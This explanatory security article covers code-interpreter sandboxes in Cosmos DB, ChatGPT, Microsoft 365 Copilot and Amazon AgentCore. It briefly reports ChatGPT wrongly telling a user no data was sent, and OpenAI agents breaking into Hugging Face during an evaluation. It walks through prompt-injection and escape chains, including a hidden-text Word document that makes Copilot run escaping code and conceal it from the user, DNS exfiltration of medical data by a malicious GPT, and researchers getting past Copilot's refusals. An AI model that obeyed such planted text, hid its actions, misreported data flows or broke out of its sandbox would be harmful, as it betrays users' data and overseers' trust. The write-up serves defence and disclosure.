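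The disagreement is partly about what counts as running code. The missing check allowed an outsider to overwrite files, including some of the Jupyter software in the container. Orca put its own code in that software, and the code ran only when the owner next opened the notebook tool. The same risk is why JupyterHub's developers don't want Marco to be able to modify the packages his own server uses. Orca demonstrated the attack on its own workspace and did not claim to have reached data in a database.

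Microsoft said 99.8% of Cosmos DB customers did not use notebooks, so the flaw could have affected at most 0.2% of them. Neither Microsoft nor Orca gave an absolute number. Each affected customer was exposed for at most an hour at a time. After ChaosDB, Microsoft had made notebooks opt-in and workspaces temporary, which limited the damage but did not prevent the flaw.

Craig Burland, an information security officer at Inversion6, told SC Media that Microsoft's quick response seemed to confirm the threat. The speed of the response is weak evidence, since restoring a missing login check can be quick whether or not the flaw is dangerous. His stronger point was that Microsoft should have treated "only authenticated users can access the notebook" as a basic requirement from the start.

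### Services that trust the container

A kernel runs any code its user sends, so a customer can put anything in a request from their container. A service that accepts requests merely because they come from inside the container is in effect accepting them from the customer. Every such service becomes part of the barrier between customers, even if its designers never thought of it that way.

WireServer gives a virtual machine's settings to programs running on it. This makes sense on an ordinary rented machine, because one customer controls the whole machine. With Cosmos DB notebooks, Microsoft controlled the machine and the customer controlled one container on it, so WireServer gave Microsoft's secrets to the customer.

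Several changes could have broken the ChaosDB chain. Running the C# kernel without root would have stopped these researchers, but anyone who found another way to become root inside the container could still have carried out the rest of the chain. A more durable fix, which Wiz recommends, is to enforce the firewall rules outside the container, where root inside it cannot change them. Internal services could also have verified who was making each request, because Wiz found that WireServer accepted a certificate the researchers had made themselves.

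Separate encryption keys for each customer would have helped even if all of these measures had failed. The researchers would still have seen a list of other customers' secrets, but they could not have decrypted them with the certificate they had obtained.

Microsoft retired the built-in notebooks on 30 March 2024. Its *Azure Cosmos DB built-in Jupyter notebooks will be retired March 30, 2024* (2023) recommended running notebooks in Visual Studio Code instead, citing better editing tools rather than security.

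The same problem later appeared in a part of Cosmos DB unrelated to Jupyter. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026, describes a flaw in Gremlin, one of the service's query languages. Cosmos DB translated customers' Gremlin queries into program code and ran it with restrictions, which the researchers bypassed. Their code then ran on a shared gateway that could use a signing key valid for the whole platform. With that key, an attacker could have obtained the primary key of any Cosmos DB account. Wiz concludes that a provider should assume that a customer controls everything inside their isolation boundary, and keep privileged credentials outside it.

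Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of the report in November 2025 and again found no misuse by anyone else. It took until July 2026 to replace the design that had made one key so powerful.

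## OpenAI's Code Interpreter: a kernel that belongs to a session

Microsoft ran its notebooks next to live databases and put the keys inside the container, whereas OpenAI's Code Interpreter starts with an empty environment. The developer adds the files a task needs, and OpenAI deletes everything in the environment after a period of inactivity.

OpenAI first released Code Interpreter to ChatGPT users as an early test in March 2023, and to subscribers as a beta that July. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) quotes the company's description of a Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment", with temporary disk space and a session that stayed alive during a chat. Developers can now add a tool of the same name to their own applications through the Responses API, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models.

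### Asking for a kernel

Suppose a company builds a sales assistant on this API, and Ana asks it which region earned least. The application sends OpenAI a request like this:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "tools": [{
    "type": "code_interpreter",
    "container": {"type": "auto", "memory_limit": "4g"}
  }],
  "input": "Which region had the lowest revenue?"
}
```

The `tools` entry lets the model run Python but doesn't require it to. The model's name for the tool is the "python tool", so OpenAI advises developers to use that name in a prompt when they need a clear reference to it.

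The `container` entry determines which environment the code runs in. In automatic mode, shown here, OpenAI creates a container or reuses an active one from an earlier tool call in the model's context. In explicit mode, the application creates the container with a separate request and passes its identifier, such as `cntr_abc123`, instead of the settings above. The application can read an automatic container's identifier in the response.

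Explicit mode takes an extra step, but it lets the developer decide exactly which requests share a kernel, which matters if the application has many users. The requests in OpenAI's guide authenticate with the developer's API key and don't identify the person asking the question. OpenAI can therefore keep different developers' containers separate, but the developer has to keep Ana's container separate from Marco's. If the application attached Ana's container identifier to Marco's question, the model could answer him using her variables and files, and no isolation technology at OpenAI would prevent it.

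A container has 1 GB of memory by default, and developers can pay for 4, 16 or 64 GB. The limit can't be changed after the container is created, so an application that runs out of memory halfway through an analysis has to create a larger container and load everything again.

Developers can also load "skills" into a container when they create it. These are folders of instructions and supporting files, sometimes including scripts, so some of the code that runs there may come from whoever wrote the skill.

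### One analysis over three calls

A developer posted a copy of the tool's instructions to the model in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 / o4-mini unable to output files with Code Interpreter tool*. The instructions describe a "stateful Jupyter notebook environment" where user files go in `/mnt/data` and a run times out after 600 seconds. From this description, the model should expect a kernel that keeps its variables, but the description doesn't establish which software OpenAI runs. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention Jupyter.

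Suppose Ana's application uses an explicit container. At 10:00 she attaches a file, `sales.csv`, to her question. OpenAI automatically copies files in the model's input to the container, and the model runs this:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("/mnt/data/sales.csv")
sales["revenue"] = sales["units"] * sales["price"]
print(len(sales))
```

At 10:05 she asks for the region with the lowest revenue. The application sends the same container identifier, and the model continues from where it stopped:

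```python
by_region = sales.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum()
by_region.to_csv("/mnt/data/by_region.csv")
print(by_region.idxmin())
```

This works without reading the file again because `sales`, including its new column, is still in the kernel's memory. The model's next message cites `by_region.csv` with an identifier that the application can use to download it.

Ana then goes to a meeting. When she asks for a chart at 10:40, the request fails because the container expired after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI doesn't let developers revive an expired container, so the application has to create a new one and upload `sales.csv` again.

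| What the analysis produced | At 10:05, in the same container | At 10:40, after expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Variables (`sales`, `by_region`) and loaded packages | Available | Lost |
| The uploaded file | Available | Gone from OpenAI's container, so the application needs its own copy |
| `by_region.csv` | Available once the code has written it | Lost unless the application downloaded it in time |
| Printed results and the model's answers | In the conversation | Still in the conversation, if the application kept it |
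| The container's name and settings | Available | OpenAI keeps a snapshot |

If the application passes the old conversation to the model, the model may write code that plots `by_region`, because its context still contains the line that created that variable. Python will report that the name is not defined. The model can redo the earlier steps, but it might not do so identically. If it treats missing values differently the second time, the chart will not match the answer Ana received at 10:05.

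Expiry limits how long OpenAI's environment holds Ana's data, but it doesn't remove rows that the code printed, because those have already entered the model's context. The container may also last more than 20 minutes after she leaves, because any operation on it restarts the countdown, even a request that only retrieves it. A monitoring script that checked the container every ten minutes would keep it alive, and the guide gives no maximum lifetime. According to OpenAI's *Create container*, developers can set a different number of minutes, but OpenAI always counts them from the last activity.

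OpenAI accepts many file types, including Python pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Loading a stranger's pickle file on Ana's laptop would be as risky as running a cell from a stranger's notebook. In the container, code hidden in the file can do only what the model's own code could do, but that includes reading her other uploads or altering a result.

### Why the kernel keeps its variables

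OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, to use Python as part of their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The Python tool used in training was stateful, which OpenAI says in the documentation, *gpt-oss*, makes it easier to run code between stretches of reasoning. For example, a model can load a table, think about what it sees, then query the same table again.

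The sample Python tool that OpenAI published with these models is stateless, so OpenAI replaced the tool's usual description with an accurate one to avoid misleading the model. OpenAI also warns that the sample runs code in a permissive Docker container, which could cause problems if a prompt injection succeeds, and recommends that developers add their own restrictions before real use.

E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for code that models write, ran into the need for state from the other side. According to E2B's *Code Interpreter SDK*, models often split their code into blocks, each of which refers to the one before, as people do in notebooks. E2B's earlier sandbox treated every run as independent. Its own example shows why this was a problem:

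```python
x = 1        # first run
x += 1; x    # second run
```

The second run gives 2 with a shared kernel and fails without one, because `x` no longer exists. E2B found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote code as though they were in a notebook even when developers told them otherwise, so it put a Jupyter server inside its sandbox. This also let E2B handle charts through Jupyter's messages instead of its earlier workarounds.

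E2B runs each sandbox on Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, according to its *Build AI data analyst with sandboxed code execution using TS, and GPT-4o*. The Jupyter server therefore does not have to provide the isolation, and anyone who controls the kernel controls only a small virtual machine that E2B can throw away. Datalayer's *E2B Code Sandbox*, a 2026 guide to connecting Jupyter MCP Server to E2B, still describes a Jupyter kernel in the sandbox.

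E2B's account is plausible, but it rests on experience with models from 2024 and earlier, and the company had a product to sell. Newer models may well be better at writing self-contained programs when a developer asks for them. Keeping state between runs also creates a security risk, because hostile code that the model runs can change a variable or replace a function that the model uses later. A sandbox that starts afresh for every run avoids this problem, except in any files it carries over.

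Among other providers, Anthropic's tool normally carries only files from one run to the next, while Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a Jupyter kernel. Google's tool differed most clearly in its time limit. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) found that Google documented a 30-second limit per run in mid-2025, and found no documented limit for OpenAI, Anthropic or the French company Mistral. Under the instructions the developer posted, a five-minute calculation would finish in OpenAI's container, but Google's service would have stopped it.

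### What the code can connect to

The request that creates a container can include a network policy. The policy either disables outgoing connections or permits them only to domains on a list:

```json
"network_policy": {
  "type": "allowlist",
  "allowed_domains": ["api.example.com"]
}
```

OpenAI's reference page does not give a default for this setting. The instructions in the forum thread told the model that internet access was disabled, which suggests that containers are offline by default. A developer who depends on that should still set `disabled` explicitly. Enabling access may take more than one step. In another thread, *Responses API Outage*, a developer troubleshooting a problem mentions a separate list of domains in the platform's data settings. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore also requires customers to choose a network mode.

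OpenAI explained how it enforces these policies when it introduced its shell tool, which can run any program, not only Python, in hosted containers. In *From model to agent*, Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) write that all outgoing requests pass through a proxy, a separate program that checks each one against the list. In Microsoft's Cosmos DB notebooks, by contrast, the firewall rules were inside the container.

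OpenAI's proxy also handles passwords and keys. Suppose the sales assistant has to fetch exchange rates from a service that requires a key. The developer gives OpenAI the key and the domain it belongs to. The container holds only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to that domain. If Ana's spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to print all the keys, the model can print only the placeholder.

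The key is safe from theft, but code in the container can still use it. An injected instruction could make the model send requests to the exchange-rate service in the developer's name. Data can also leave through any approved service that accepts uploads. A developer who needs live data gets the most protection from a short list of services that only return information and a key with few permissions.

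### What outsiders found in ChatGPT's environment

Apart from the network policy, OpenAI publishes little about how it isolates containers. Its guide does not name the virtualisation software or list the internal services that a container can reach. Most of the public evidence comes from security researchers who examined ChatGPT, and it doesn't establish how containers created through the API behave.

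#### Files shared between GPTs

Each ChatGPT user had a separate container, but the GPTs they used shared its files, according to *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. A GPT is a customised version of ChatGPT, and anyone can publish one. If a user worked on a private file and then used a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read or overwrite the file.

OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. No tenant had reached another tenant's container. OpenAI had isolated users from one another, but instructions from several authors were running within a single user's environment.

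#### Name lookups that left the sandbox

ChatGPT's Python environment was meant to have no direct internet access, and ordinary connections failed. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that it could still make DNS lookups, which translate website names into numeric addresses. Other servers forward a lookup until it reaches one responsible for that name, so the lookup can carry a little information out of the sandbox, and the reply can carry some back.

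An attacker had to get malicious instructions into the conversation, for instance by publishing a prompt that promised to unlock paid features or by building the instructions into a GPT. Check Point demonstrated the second method with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the GPT sent the patient's name and the model's medical assessment to the researchers' server. The same channel let the researchers run commands in the container without the commands or results appearing in the chat.

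ChatGPT normally asks users to approve a transfer to an outside service. Here it did not ask, and when the user asked whether the file had been sent anywhere, it said no. According to Check Point, the model assumed the environment could not send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer. A model's assurance about where data went is weak evidence because it depends on what the model has learned about the sandbox, not on a record of the traffic.

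OpenAI told the researchers that it had already identified the underlying problem, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence of malicious use.

#### A package server that every container could reach

In September 2026, Check Point published another finding, about the internal server from which OpenAI's containers could fetch software packages without internet access. Containers belonging to different accounts could not connect to one another, but all of them could connect to this server. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach notes to a package's entry on the server that every other container could read.

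An attacker could therefore leave instructions and collect the results there. The victim first had to use a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there. The damage depended on what the victim had connected to ChatGPT. In Check Point's demonstration, the model read email from a connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question.

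OpenAI shut down the package server. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the channel was already closed when Check Point completed its report. Like WireServer in Cosmos DB, the package server had become part of the barrier between tenants.

Both Check Point attacks needed a person to supply hostile text. In August 2026, however, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. The agents were not using Code Interpreter, but the incident shows that a provider may have to treat the model itself as an untrusted author of code.

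### CIRCLE: will a model overload its own sandbox?

A model gives some protection by refusing harmful requests before any code reaches the sandbox. In July 2025, Chua measured this protection with CIRCLE, a benchmark of requests that use up processor time, memory or disk space. Unlike CIBER, CIRCLE tests the hosted tools themselves.

It contains 1,260 prompts. Sixty are open requests for a heavy task, with 20 for each resource. In one, the user asks the model to encode and decode a large array repeatedly for 90 to 150 seconds. The other 1,200 disguise another 60 tasks, each with 20 different cover stories. In a typical cover story, the user is calibrating a system that adds computers when demand rises. OpenAI's o3-pro model helped write the prompts, and a person reviewed them.

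Chua sent each prompt to seven models with their providers' own interpreters turned on, so the code actually ran. Another model, GPT-4.1, then sorted the results into six categories. The figures are percentages of all the prompts.

| Model | Completed the task | Timed out | Wrote inadequate code | Asked a question | Offered a safer task | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.2 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
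| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 40.5 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 26.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.2 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 37.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 20.3 | 53.0 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 19.8 | 65.1 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.4 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 14.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Every model refused fewer than 10% of the prompts. Chua finds it paradoxical that o4-mini refused most often and also completed the most tasks. The table suggests that o4-mini completed the most tasks despite its refusals because it almost never stopped to ask a question and seldom wrote code that fell short of the task. GPT-4.1 Mini stopped to ask a question for more than a third of the prompts.

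It is less clear whether the low refusal rates are bad. Programmers often run load tests, and a model that refused them would be annoying to work with. Chua also kept the prompts within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, about 1 to 2 GB of memory and no network, so a completed task used resources that the provider had made available and did not break out of the sandbox. The benchmark did not measure effects on other customers.

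The time-outs are hard to interpret for a related reason. Chua counts them as possible resource exhaustion, and the three Gemini models had the most. But Google stopped each run after 30 seconds, so a task that had to last 90 seconds could not succeed there. The time limit is meant to stop such runs, so for the provider a time-out may be a better result than a run that finishes.

Chua concludes that disguised prompts get past the models' defences more easily, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports that models completed 25% of open requests and 16% of disguised ones, while 6.7% of open requests and 29.3% of disguised ones timed out. These figures appear to describe Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, because they reproduce that model's row in the table when combined and are far from the average for all seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, by contrast, timed out more often on open requests (83.3%)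 than on disguised ones (64.2%). o4-mini did complete more of the disguised tasks (70.7% against 60%), but refusals don't explain the gap, since it refused 7.4% of the disguised prompts and, by the paper's totals, at most one of the 60 open ones.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 graded its own answers as well as the other models'. The paper gives the time limit for each task as five minutes in one place and three in another. The test program supports Anthropic's and Mistral's tools, but the results cover only Google's and OpenAI's, and both companies have since replaced the models tested. The prompts are fixed, so the tests don't measure how a model responds to a user who adapts after a refusal.

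The most immediate risk to a developer may be the bill. Chua put the price of an OpenAI session at about three cents, or $30 for a thousand tests, not counting the model's text. Memory above 1 GB costs more. A stranger who can send the sales assistant unlimited questions can run up the bill without escaping the container. OpenAI's isolation protects other customers from that stranger, but it doesn't protect the developer from the charges. The application has to limit how many containers each user can start and how large they are.

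## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a Jupyter kernel in an Azure session

Outsiders know more about the interpreter in Microsoft 365 Copilot than about OpenAI's, because two security companies broke into it and described what they found. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant in Outlook, Word and its other office software. Eye Security, a Dutch company, became root in the container in 2025 but found no use for that access. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data-security company Rubrik, took control of the machine running the container in 2026.

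### What Copilot's interpreter is for

Copilot writes and runs Python when a task involves calculation or producing a file. According to Microsoft's *Add the code interpreter capability to your agent*, it can draw charts from an uploaded spreadsheet, edit images and create Word, Excel and PDF files. Users can look at the code that drew a chart, and they can download any files Copilot makes only while the session is active.

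The sales assistant in OpenAI's example had access only to what its developer gave it. Copilot can read Ana's mail, files, calendar and chats with her permissions, which makes it useful at work. Little of this normally enters the interpreter, which receives the data a task needs, but the amount is growing. Copilot can now pass the interpreter files it found by searching the company's documents, even if Ana did not attach them, according to Microsoft's *Files found via Chat search can be now analyzed by code interpreter* (2025).

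### Inside the session

In *How we Rooted Copilot*, Bernard (2025) describes exploring the interpreter on behalf of Eye Security in April 2025, soon after Microsoft added it to the business version of Copilot. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) describes finding nearly the same setup a year later, on behalf of Rubrik. Copilot often refused to run code that seemed to be probing its environment, but both researchers got around these refusals.

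The model's code ran in an IPython kernel, under an unprivileged account called `ubuntu`. Several other processes supported it:

| Process | Account | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Startup script | root | Started everything else |
| Monitoring script | root, in 2025 | Checked that Jupyter was running and restarted it if not |
| Jupyter and the kernel | `ubuntu` | Ran the model's code |
| Relay program | `ubuntu` | Received code from Copilot, passed it to the kernel and moved files in and out |
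| Apache Tika | `ubuntu` | Extracted text from documents |
| Web proxy | `ubuntu` | Refused every outgoing request |

The requests that the relay program received were very simple. Bernard captured one that contained only the code to run.

Uploaded files arrived in a shared folder, `/mnt/data`, and Copilot collected finished files from there. Lahav noticed that this folder was stored on the host machine's disk, not in the container's file system, so software on the host could also read and write it.

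In 2025 a setting turned off outgoing network traffic, and Bernard guessed that Microsoft had installed the proxy for a future feature. In 2026 Lahav found that DNS lookups did not work either, which closed the route that Check Point had used to get data out of ChatGPT. His attempts to reach the cloud's metadata address timed out, and he could not communicate with other Copilot sessions, in his own account or another.

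### Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions

Lahav eventually saw network traffic that named the service running the container, Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, which Microsoft sells to any developer who needs to run untrusted code. The developer's application sends code to a pool of sessions with an identifier it chooses, such as a conversation number. Azure reuses the session with that identifier if one is running and otherwise starts a new one. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* gives a limit of 220 seconds per run. It also warns developers that the identifier is sensitive and that their application must restrict each user to their own sessions. Developers have a similar responsibility with OpenAI's containers.

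Chu (2024) had already announced, in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*, that Microsoft Copilot used more than 400,000 dynamic sessions a day, one for each conversation, but did not name the 365 edition.

Lahav rented dynamic sessions through his own Azure account and found the same folders, services and flaws. This made the research much easier because he could send code directly instead of persuading a chatbot to run it. It also answered a reasonable doubt about the earlier work, since he got the same result with no model involved. Models can invent output, and one commenter in the Hacker News discussion *How We Rooted Copilot* (2025) suspected that Copilot had made up the process list that Bernard published.

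#### How Microsoft describes the isolation

Microsoft says that a boundary created by Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines, "fully" isolates each session. In its overview of the service, Microsoft says that sessions are isolated from one another and from the host environment. When it launched the service, Microsoft recommended it for "hostile multi-tenant scenarios", in which customers may attack one another. Developers decide for each pool whether its sessions can make outgoing connections, according to Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes*.

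Microsoft also says that Copilot's interpreter runs code in a fresh virtual machine that allows no traffic in or out, and that Azure destroys the machine after the session. The company says it scans all code in real time and immediately ends a session if the code tries to gain higher privileges.

Both researchers gained higher privileges anyway. Some of Lahav's sessions ended during his attempts, but he traced that to a vital process that had failed to restart. Microsoft does not say when it introduced the scanning, so it may not have existed yet or may have missed the researchers' activity.

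### Root in the container, and nothing beyond it

The flaw Bernard found was in the monitoring script, which ran as root and checked on Jupyter every two seconds. The script called a standard Linux program by name, without its full path, and the `ubuntu` account could write to a folder that came before the program's real location in `PATH`, the list of folders the system searches for programs. Untrusted code could therefore put its own program of the same name in that folder, and the script would run it as root.

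JupyterHub's developers warn administrators about the same mistake in the `PATH` of single-user servers. The security blog mbgsec (2025) described the mistake as common in containers and reported that a similar flaw had earlier allowed an escape from the code sandbox of Zapier, an automation company.

Bernard wrote that root access had gained him "absolutely nothing". Root's home folder was empty, the logs held nothing interesting, and Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out of a container.

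Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April 2025. On 25 July, Microsoft told the company that it had fixed the flaw and rated it moderate. Microsoft pays rewards only for flaws it rates important or critical, so Eye Security received no reward, only an acknowledgement on a web page.

Techzine's *Critical vulnerability discovered in Copilot Enterprise* (2025) said attackers could run code on the "underlying system". The phrase is misleading if it suggests the host machine, because Bernard never got out of the container.

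### Did root in the container matter?

Hacker News commenters disagreed about Microsoft's rating. simonw argued that the flaw did not really matter, since an attacker could damage only a container that nobody else used. Another thought even "moderate" might be too high, because severity should depend on impact. A third said there are probably many ways to become root in such a container, and it would be silly for Microsoft to pay for each of them if none is dangerous.

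ajross disagreed, replying that modern attacks combine several flaws. In ajross's view, saying that the container was still secure meant only that these researchers had found no way out, and a later flaw in the virtualisation software or a mistake in its configuration could provide one.

Several people worried that if Microsoft pays nothing for root access, a researcher may keep quiet about it until someone discovers a way out of the container, and that a criminal certainly would. DSMan195276 argued that Microsoft should pay something if root in the container matters, and should not have classed it as a vulnerability if it doesn't.

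The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft can reasonably want to fix a flaw that would make a second flaw worse without valuing it as highly as a complete escape. Its rating also matched what anyone had shown in July 2025. But ajross was right that the rating depended on the other barriers, and nobody outside Microsoft had tested them all.

### From the session to the node

Lahav reported two flaws to Microsoft on 10 February 2026. One was another way to become root inside the container, because the `ubuntu` account could edit the startup script that root was running. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that Bernard found, but a second root process had the same weakness.

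The other flaw, CVE-2026-32193, was in the node, the machine in a Kubernetes cluster that runs the container. It let code in the session take control of that machine. The table lists the barriers between an attacker's code and other people's data, what each depended on, and what Lahav found.

| Barrier | What it depended on | What Lahav found |
|---|---|---|
| The unprivileged account | Root processes use only files that the account cannot change | The account could change a script that root was running |
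| The container | Code inside cannot contact the node's internal services | The session was exposed to the node's network, so its code could send requests to one of them |
| The service on the node | Only the node's own software sends it requests | It required no login and did not check what the requests contained |
| The network block | The session's traffic has no way around the block | The block did not cover the node, which could connect to the internet |
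| Separation between tenants | One customer's node gives no access to another customer | He could not reach any other tenant |

The service belongs to Azure Container Runtime and helps a node start a container before the whole image has downloaded. It saved settings about where to fetch the rest as files on the node, in a location that depended on a name in the request. It did not check the name, so a request could make it write somewhere else, and because it ran as root, it could write almost anywhere. A second unchecked input gave the sender control over much of what it wrote. Lahav used this to run programs as root, which is usually possible for someone who can write files as root on a Linux machine.

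Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as a host-level service "that was not intended for unauthenticated access". Its designers evidently expected that only the node's own software could contact it. Microsoft had made a similar assumption about WireServer before ChaosDB. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026) covers a later briefing in Tokyo, where Lahav blamed an unnecessarily wide attack surface. Copilot's interpreter has no obvious need to connect to the software that downloads container images.

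#### What root in the container contributed

Lahav had root in the container and had found a flaw in a service he could not identify, but he could do no harm with either, which at first seemed to support the sceptics of 2025. He assumed the service ran in a neighbouring container with no network access and left the project for about a month. He changed his mind when he worked out that the service was writing to the node.

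Root access helped Lahav mainly by letting him watch the traffic that named dynamic sessions, and Chu's announcement could have given him much the same information. His summary of the full attack includes becoming root, but he also says that anyone who could get a request to the service, even indirectly through a flaw in another application, could take over the node. If so, root access may not have been necessary for the escape. Although ajross was right that more than one flaw can combine into a serious attack, Bernard's kind of flaw may not have been essential to this one.

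#### Which of Microsoft's assurances failed

Lahav checked whether he could reach other customers' containers from the node and found that his was the only one there. He concluded that Azure's isolation between tenants had held. He checked only the nodes he used, and he was only one researcher, but his finding agrees with Microsoft's statement that each session has its own virtual machine.

It is less clear where the Hyper-V boundary lay. The node itself showed signs of being a virtual machine. If it was the one that Microsoft assigns to a session, Lahav broke out of a container but stayed inside the Hyper-V boundary, and Microsoft was wrong to say that the virtual machine allowed no outgoing traffic. If the session had a separate virtual machine within the node, Microsoft was right that its outgoing traffic was blocked but wrong that the session was isolated from its host. Neither Lahav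 nor Microsoft says which arrangement applied.

### From a document to Ana's mailbox

A node needs a network connection to download container images and communicate with Azure's control systems. The session did not need one, and Microsoft had carefully blocked its network access. Once Lahav controlled the node, he could use its connection to send out data from the session, such as a document a user had uploaded. For about a week, he thought this was the most an attacker could gain.

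An attacker could also send text in the other direction, through the node to the session and then to Copilot as the output of a program. If Copilot treated that output as instructions, it would carry them out with the user's permissions and return the answer by the same route. The attacker could then read the answer and choose the next instruction. Lahav calls this remote prompt execution, by analogy with remote code execution, and named his version ChatMate.

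Suppose Ana receives a Word document that looks like a routine letter but contains hidden text addressed to Copilot. She uploads it and asks Copilot to help fill in the details. Copilot follows the hidden text and runs code in her session. The code escapes to the node and connects to the attacker. The hidden text also tells Copilot to treat the code's output as instructions and not to mention the code to Ana, so she sees an ordinary answer about the letter. In the demonstration at the Tokyo briefing, the attacker meanwhile asked Copilot for documents containing passwords and for a summary of private meetings.

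The attacker did not need access to Microsoft's mail or file servers, because Copilot already had permission to read Ana's data. A stronger sandbox could prevent this attack by leaving the attacker no way to send instructions in or get answers out, but it would not change how much Copilot can read.

Lahav explained the risk in Tokyo with a framework that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2025. An assistant becomes dangerous when it can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources and communicate externally. Microsoft had removed the interpreter's ability to communicate externally, but the escape to the node restored it.

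Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Rubrik recorded its demonstration, so Lahav simulated the connection between the node and the attacker. He says the rest was real. The exchange could last only until Copilot reached its turn limit. Lahav says any other form of prompt injection, including one hidden in an email, could start the exchange instead of the document.

Rubrik presents ChatMate as the first documented case of remote prompt execution, a category Rubrik defined itself. Lahav acknowledges that Reprompt, an earlier attack by the security company Varonis, worked in a closely related way. Reprompt sent a series of instructions that depended on Copilot's previous answers, but it used internet access that Copilot was supposed to have. ChatMate is new because it created its own connection by escaping from a sandbox that had none.

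Joe Hladik, who leads Rubrik Zero Labs, told SiliconANGLE that the technique could apply to other assistants (*AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, 2026). The general idea might apply, but the escape itself depended on a Microsoft component, and Rubrik has not published a similar result against another company's interpreter.

### Affected products and fixes

Lahav counts five separate weaknesses. Two were in dynamic sessions, namely the route to root and the exposure to the node's network. The other three were in the service on the node, which lacked a login and failed to check two kinds of input. They affected four products:

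- Microsoft 365 Copilot, through its interpreter;
- Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, which runs the interpreter;
- Azure Container Apps, the wider service for running customers' applications;
- Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), with which customers run their own clusters, if they had turned on the feature that starts containers before their images finish downloading.

| | Eye Security's flaw | Root access in the container, Rubrik | Escape to the node, Rubrik |
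|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 18 April 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fixed | By 25 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 | Mid-April 2026 |
| What an attacker gained | Root in the container | Root in the container | Control of the node and its internet connection |
| Reward | None | None mentioned | $48,000 |

SiliconANGLE dates the fix to mid-March, which fits the fix for the first of Rubrik's two flaws but not the one for the escape. Microsoft published its advisory on 9 June. Lahav published his account on 6 August and presented the work at the Black Hat security conference the same day.

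CVE-2026-32193 scores 8.8 out of 10, which is "high" on the standard scale, though Microsoft rates it "critical". The score is for an attacker who can already run code in a container on the node and needs few privileges and no help from anyone else. It does not cover the attack on Copilot, which also required someone to give Copilot a hostile document. Microsoft reported no known exploitation and considered it unlikely.

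Microsoft repaired its own servers, so Copilot's users did not have to do anything. But its advisory tells AKS customers to upgrade their node image to version v0.20260213.5 or later. Until they do, an attacker who can run code in a container that shares the node's network may still be able to take over the node, even if nobody in the company uses Copilot.

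## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: network modes and the interpreter's credentials

Code in Amazon's interpreter may be able to do serious harm without leaving its session, because the developer can give the interpreter a cloud identity with its own permissions. Lahav, by contrast, had to escape from Copilot's container before he could do any harm.

The interpreter is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what steps to take. According to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, the tool runs Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, for 15 minutes by default and up to eight hours if the developer requests it. Applications can send it files of up to 100 MB directly and larger ones through S3, Amazon's file-storage service.

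### One microVM per session

AgentCore creates a new microVM for each session, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust, reports that the microVMs run on Firecracker. BeyondTrust criticised the product's network controls but praised its use of microVMs, and wrote that some competing services isolate code less well.

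AWS gives more detail about AgentCore Runtime, the sister service that hosts the agents. According to *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each session has its own processor, memory and file system, and AWS shuts down the microVM and clears its memory when the session ends.

AWS also says that Runtime does not check which user a session belongs to, so the developer's application has to keep track of this, as with OpenAI's containers. The application also has to do this for the interpreter, because it sends code to the interpreter with a session identifier.

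### Three network modes

A developer can use an interpreter that AWS has already set up or create a custom one. For a custom interpreter, the developer chooses a network mode, and AWS requires a new interpreter if the choice changes later. The modes, as AWS's *Resource management* now describes them, are:

| Mode | What the code can connect to |
|---|---|
| Public | The internet |
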